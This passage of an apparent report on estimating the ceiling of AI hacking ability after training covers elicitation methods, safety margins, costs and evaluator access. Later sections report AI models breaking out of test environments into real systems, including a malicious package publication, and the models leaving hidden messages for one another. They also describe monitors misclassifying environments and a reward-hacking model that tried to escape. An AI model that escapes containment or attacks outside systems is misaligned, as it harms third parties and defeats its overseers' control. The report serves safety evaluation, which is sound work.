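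*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when the model's original training had left room for improvement on that type of task and the practice tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. Published CTF solutions are common, while full records of long intrusions are probably rarer, so training might add more new ability on long attacks than on familiar puzzles. None of the hacking studies covered so far has tested this directly.

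Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that use a search tool. They trained one copy of a small model by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, on the same 200 problems. Each copy then had 64 attempts at three sets of 100 test problems:

| Problems solved at least once | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
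|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities on problems where one search depends on another, but the data support this only weakly. The trained agent solved five of these problems that the original agent had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. If the training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both sets of search problems gives a split of ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

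The two training methods differ more clearly on dependent searches, where reinforcement learning solved nine problems that supervised fine-tuning missed, and missed only one that supervised fine-tuning solved. Still, imitation doesn't always narrow what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts.

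Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 64 about 53% of the time. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore be old ones that the original model used very rarely.

Published hacking experiments can't settle the dispute because they allow too few attempts. The imitation-trained model in the Cyber-Zero experiment outperformed its original version with up to five attempts, and the cryptography models had eight attempts. In the mathematics experiments, the original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

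### Using many attempts in place of training

If Yue and colleagues are right, evaluators have a cheaper way to estimate what reinforcement learning could achieve. They can run the original model hundreds of times on each task and count the tasks it solves at least once. Yue and colleagues use the original model's pass@256 as an approximate upper bound on the trained model's single-attempt success rate. The bound is loose, because every training algorithm they tested stayed more than 40 percentage points below it.

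By the same reasoning, an attacker whose target can be reset could make more attempts instead of training the model. If the target allows only one attempt, training is useful whichever side is right.

If reinforcement learning adds ability, repeated attempts with the original model will miss some tasks that a trained model could solve. Training on examples from a stronger model creates the same problem. An evaluator who relies only on repeated attempts would therefore underestimate the upper limit.

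To check whether training added new skill or made existing skill more reliable, an evaluator can give the original model many more tries at the tasks that only the trained version solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes such a check on 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although on average only 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. The training had therefore made existing skill more reliable. The paper reports that longer training also added a modest amount of real reasoning ability.

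### Safety margins and METR's guidance

Goemans and colleagues propose a conservative threshold to account for attackers with better data or methods. If 50% on a test would be dangerous and a better-equipped attacker might add 12 points to the evaluator's trained score, the developer should act when that score reaches 38%.

The hard part is choosing the margin, here 12. It has to cover how much higher the model would score if someone else trained it better than the evaluator did. Published training gains don't measure this, because they compare a trained model with a prompted one.

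METR tried to estimate how much further work could add in a 2024 study of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes automated summaries, OpenAI's own post-training had raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gain was not statistically significant. This suggests that evaluators need a much smaller margin for a model that a competent team has already trained well. But the models are old, and METR cautions that others could probably do significantly better, especially with access to the weights.

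*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* measures improvements in a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the computing power of the original training would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If better tools and fine-tuning give a gain of five, the evaluator can treat the model as if it had been trained with five times as much computing power. The unit is useful when a model already scores near the top of a test and has few percentage points left to gain.

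METR's elicitation guidance reduces the margin an evaluator needs by dealing with failures that someone else could easily fix. It covers autonomous abilities in general, not just hacking. The evaluator sorts failures into three groups:

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or submits an answer without checking it | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts it as a success |
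| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, but counts it as a failure if it remains in the final test |
| Trade-off | The model works so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it in either of these ways |

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, submits a wrong answer without checking it in 15, and fails in the other 55 because it lacks the ability. Counting the unchecked answers as successes gives 45%. This is probably an overestimate, because some of those 15 runs would have failed even if the model had checked its answer, but erring high is useful when estimating an upper limit.

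The evaluator should also state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to do so. METR acknowledges that its procedure can still give too low a result if the evaluator overlooks a fixable weakness, or too high a result if they treat a real weakness as spurious.

### Extrapolating from a training curve

Another way to estimate a ceiling is to plot the score against the amount of training and see where it levels off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve:

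R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the score after training with computing power C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the plateau. M is the computing power that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their experiments used more than 400,000 hours of computing on AI chips, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), which describes the method as a reliable way to predict the results of large runs from early runs that use less computing power.

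The plateau has two limitations for an evaluator. Khatri and colleagues measured it on held-out tasks of the same kind as the practice tasks, so a plateau on CTF challenges would not predict one on cyber ranges. The plateau also depends on the training method. Letting the model write longer answers raised it in their experiments, so an attacker with a better method could exceed the evaluator's plateau without using more computing power.

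The choice of curve matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped curve with one that rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles. Both fitted the measured scores well but gave different predictions beyond them, and neither was consistently better at extrapolation. An invented example shows how large the difference can become. Take an S-shaped curve with a starting score of 20%, a plateau of 50%, M = 100 and B = 1, and compare it with a steady rise of 5 points per doubling:

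| Computing power | S-shaped curve | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 35% | 35% |
| 200 | 40% | 40% |
| 800 | 47% | 50% |
| 3,200 | 49% | 60% |

An evaluator who stopped at 200 units could not tell which curve was right. If the danger threshold were 50%, training would never quite reach it on one curve, but an attacker with four times the computing power would reach it on the other.

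### Testing again after release

Since evaluators can't foresee every improvement, they can repeat the test as methods get better. Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor how people use a model and how attacks change, and to revise the safety argument when new evidence appears. They also want a plan for taking the model offline quickly. That plan doesn't work for open weights, so they say developers may need to anticipate more before an open release.

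Repeat tests are worthwhile even between major releases. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview within weeks of the first, and it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. In the first test, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so even the original version might have done better with a higher limit.

For an open-weight model, evaluators can use a later test to warn defenders and to check whether the original margin was large enough. Suppose an evaluator measures 38% after training and adds a margin of 12 points, for a ceiling of 50%. If a new training method raises the same model's score to 56% a year later, the margin was at least 6 points too small, and the evaluator should use a larger one for the next model.

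### When a test is too easy to show a gain

All these methods need a test that the model can still fail. If the original model already solves every task on it, the trained version can't score higher, however much it has improved.

AISI's narrow hacking tasks have nearly reached this point. AISI estimates that each of the six longest would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed it. Without the limit, success rates on the whole suite are too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models can handle.

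AISI keeps the limit to compare models, although it knows the limit understates their abilities. An evaluator measuring the gain from training faces the same conflict. A tight limit leaves room for the score to rise, but an attacker has no reason to keep to it, so the trained score under that limit is a poor estimate of the model's maximum ability.

A harder version of the same test can leave room to measure gains from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which training can't raise. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, so training could still raise that score by up to 61 points.

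New tests can become too easy quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

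GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, so a modest gain from training might not have produced a single complete attack. The range was too easy for the two newer models to show any gain in the pass rate. Irregular's long attack scenarios were more informative for these generations. The average success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, which left room to measure further improvement.

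A perfect score on Zero Energy is not an upper bound on the model's ability to carry out real attacks either. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The score also comes from only 12 runs, so the model's true success rate on the range could be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence.

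The result may still be enough for a decision. According to Constantin, AISI said it supports OpenAI's view that both newer models have reached the "Critical" threshold. Once a model has crossed the highest threshold in a developer's framework, the developer doesn't need a trained score to classify it.

When two models both solve every run, evaluators can still compare how long they take and how much they cost. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Comparing an original model with its trained version in the same way could reveal a gain that doesn't show up in the pass rate. Such a gain would matter because an attacker who needs a third of the time is less likely to be caught.

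## What it costs and risks to train a hacking model for a test

An evaluator may decide against training a model to hack, even if they agree that training would give a better estimate of the upper limit of its hacking ability. A serious training run takes money and time. It also produces a more dangerous model, which someone could steal and which might attack real systems during training.

### Computing, practice tasks and time

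OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, while Wei and colleagues assumed one who spent less than $36. Much of the difference comes from the number and length of the attempts. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one estimate put the computing cost of reinforcement learning at $10 to $1,000 per hard software engineering task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied that the true cost was 10 to 100 times higher.

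The practice tasks cost money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should spend at least about $500 on each task, because a poor task wastes the computing power used to train on it. Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in such tasks, expected the figure to rise about fivefold within a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that imitation websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each.

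None of these prices is specific to hacking, but they give a rough idea of what a training run on 264 tasks, the number in OpenAI's experiment, might cost:

| Item | Assumed cost per task | Cost for 264 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks, lower price | $500 | $132,000 |
| Building the tasks, higher price | $2,500 | $660,000 |
| Computing, original estimate | $10 to $1,000 | $2,640 to $264,000 |
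| Computing, after the reader's correction | $100 to $100,000 | $26,400 to $26.4 million |

The estimates of computing cost vary too widely to set a budget, so an evaluator would need a small trial run first. Long hacking attempts would push the cost towards the upper end of that range. At $10 per attempt, about the average for AISI's longest runs, 500 attempts at each task would cost $1.32 million.

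OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions, so it didn't have to build them. Realistic tasks are harder to find. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and an evaluator who trains a model on a range can't also use that range as a held-out test.

Checking the tasks takes skilled staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the hard parts of producing more tasks are coordinating the people who build them and maintaining quality. Even Anthropic, a leading developer, flagged more than 10% of its training environments during a month-long freeze on changes to them, for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

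Evaluators can reuse tasks and verifiers for later models until the tasks become too easy, which is the best reply to the objection about cost. A few million dollars is also a small expense for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, though a much larger one for a public institute or a university.

Time before a release may be scarcer than money. OpenAI saved time by trying its method on o4-mini first and then training a near-final version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores are therefore not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which describes the released version.

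### What access outside evaluators need

A developer already has the weights, the training software and staff who know the model. An outside institute can download an open-weight model, but usually only after its release, when the test result can no longer change the decision to release it.

An institute that wants to train a closed model, or any model before its release, needs either a copy of the weights or a private training service from the developer. With a service, the institute would supply practice tasks and a verifier, and the developer would run the training on its own servers. The institute could then test the trained model but not copy it. The developer would have to exempt the institute from the screening it applies to ordinary customers' training data. Because the tests would run on the same servers, the institute would have to trust the developer not to keep its private test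 tasks.

Outsiders have so far described narrower access:

- METR read documents and transcripts about OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning but did not train the model.
- AISI can switch off developers' misuse filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This helps it measure the skill a model already has.
- Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could redact their report.
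- Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, so that METR could investigate similar incidents.

A practical compromise is for the developer to train the model and an outsider to test it. OpenAI did this for biology with SecureBio, a non-profit whose tests it used on gpt-oss before and after malicious fine-tuning. AISI could test hacking models in the same way on its cyber ranges. Only the test would be independent, though, and a developer that wants to release a model has little incentive to train it as hard as an attacker would.

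### Keeping the trained model secure

A thief who stole the trained model would get the benefit of the training without paying for it. The more the training improves the model's hacking ability, the more dangerous a stolen copy would be, and the more an evaluator needs to know the result.

Wallace and colleagues did not release the weights of their trained models. Stealing them would probably have given a thief little extra hacking ability, because training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking and OpenAI was about to publish the original model. The theft of a trained version of a closed model would be much more serious, because the thief would also get the underlying model.

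Developers have to protect their strongest models whether or not they train them for tests. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the weights of the internal research model mainly responsible for the break-in. A developer with such protections could use them for a model trained for a hacking test, but a small outside group would have to build its own.

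Even a company with strong security can lose control of who uses a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can cut off access. An evaluator could reduce the risk of theft by deleting the trained weights after the test, but would then have to repeat the training to run a new test.

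### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

A model practising attacks might also attack something real. In 2026, several organisations disclosed that this had happened during tests:

| Organisation | How the models got online | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A partner's test environment had internet access by mistake | Gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
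| Google | Same partner, also by mistake | Entered three companies' systems |
| Meta | Same partner, also by mistake | Exploited a vulnerability in an outside service |
| AISI | AISI allowed internet access on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI | The models broke through the controls meant to isolate them | Broke into Hugging Face's systems |

Irregular was the partner in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to their prompts, the models had no internet access. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target.

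Google's incidents in May also involved a fictional company with a real company's name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's test. Irregular has since said it fixed all the known problems on its side.

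Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. It changed its view in September, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete their tasks. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that attempt with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

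### What the incidents show about training

All the break-ins in the table happened during tests, not training runs. They show that a capable model can do harm if its environment has a way out, and training environments can have the same faults. They don't show how often this would happen in training, or that hacking practice makes a model more likely to break out. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, similarly says that the early reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish a common technical cause or how often such incidents recur.

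The number of attempts is still a reason for concern. A test with 12 attempts at each of 264 tasks would involve 3,168 attempts, while training with 500 attempts per task would involve 132,000. If each attempt independently had the same chance of a break-in as the runs in Anthropic's July review, about 1 in 23,500, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 13% for the test and more than 99% for the training run.

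Real attempts are not independent, because one faulty environment can affect hundreds of them. The rate also varies a lot with the conditions. In AISI's test, 8% of runs involved unsanctioned actions, but the internet was open and some prompts misled the models into believing they had to go beyond the task's limits. The rate could be far below Anthropic's in a properly sealed environment.

Some direct evidence about training exists, but it is mixed. OpenAI found that models had gained unintended internet access during reinforcement learning in May and June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and had learned to leave messages for one another. One training run increasingly rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding system, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the later behaviour. A test alone doesn't risk reinforcing such behaviour, because it leaves the model's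 weights unchanged.

Anthropic's evidence is more reassuring. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, Anthropic found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. However, many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and an earlier search had missed one of the four. Anthropic also found that the models' biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

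An evaluator can reduce the risk by leaving out practice tasks that the model never solves. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test under way during the Hugging Face break-in. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their improvised message board. Excluding such tasks would therefore remove a common reason for a model to look for a way out, and would save the computing power that training would waste on them.

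Many hacking tasks don't need an internet connection either. The web browser rarely helped gpt-oss, so removing it would probably have made little difference to its results. But closing the connection doesn't always keep a model offline. The models that broke into Hugging Face got online through an internal service for installing software.

Developers have therefore added monitoring. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a system to detect escape attempts. It designed the training version of this system to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also admits its safety work has caused significant costs and delays.

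Monitoring can fail too. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in later tests.

Researchers can study some questions without running the model's commands on real computers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it while another language model simulated the results of its commands. In these simulations, the trained model tried to escape and attack other systems. Simulation is a safe way to study what a model will try to do, but it measures hacking skill poorly because a simulated computer might let an attack succeed that would fail on a real one.

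### What to publish

Defenders and officials need to know how much training improves a model's hacking ability, but a detailed account of the training could help someone repeat it. Wallace and colleagues published the general approach and the scores, arguing that the risk of sharing these high-level details did not outweigh the benefits of being open about the method. METR saw more detail in confidence.

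If the full training details aren't published, readers can't repeat the experiment exactly, so they can't easily tell whether a small gain came from the model's limits or from weak training. Giving the details to a government institute or another trusted reviewer partly solves this problem. The published account can still include the scores before and after training, the number of attempts, the approximate budget and the uncertainty, because an attacker couldn't learn how to train a model from these.

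Attackers can use the scores to judge whether training is likely to be worthwhile, so publishing a large gain could encourage some groups to try it and publishing a small one could discourage them. But defenders who never hear about a large gain can't prepare for it, and well-funded attackers can run their own experiments.

Developers have made similar choices about the 2026 incidents. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that others could study it, but in July it withheld other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. Restrictions on dangerous material can also hinder defenders. Siddik reports that Hugging Face's staff could not use commercial models to analyse the attack because the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

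### Cheaper substitutes

An evaluator who can't afford to train the largest model could train a smaller one from the same family and assume a similar gain. The published results of Zhuo and colleagues on CTF challenges, and of Lbath and colleagues on repairing vulnerabilities, show how well this would have worked:

| Model family | Gain of the smallest model | Gain of the middle model | Gain of the largest model |
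|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (CTF challenges) | 9.9 points | 9.0 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 (CTF challenges) | 6.0 points | 10.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Gemma 4 (repairs) | 4.7 points | 8.0 points | 14.7 points |

The smallest model's gain was within 2 points of the largest model's in both Qwen families, but 10 points lower in Gemma 4. A small model is useful for finding faults in the tasks and the training method, which is how OpenAI used o4-mini, but its gain can be much too low as an estimate of what training would add to a larger model.

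Evaluators also use existing products as stand-ins for models trained for the test. For their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently based on DeepSeek's R1 and adapted for web browsing, instead of training rival open-weight models. They acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for the rival models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it would if all the models had received the same training.

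Another option is to train only at major releases and apply the last measured gain to the versions in between. Minor updates can matter, though, as AISI found when it retested Mythos Preview. It would be safer to use the prompted score to decide when to train again. Suppose that 50% on a test is dangerous, the last training run added 8 points and the evaluator allows another 5 for error. The evaluator should then train the next version if that version's prompted score reaches 37%.

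The cheapest substitute is a security model that a developer has already trained for defenders, such as GPT-6 Cyber. An outside evaluator with approved access can compare it with the general model without paying for training or storing any weights. The difference is only a minimum for what training can add, because developers also train such models to show restraint. Few models have such a version, and an attacker with an open-weight model would start from different weights.
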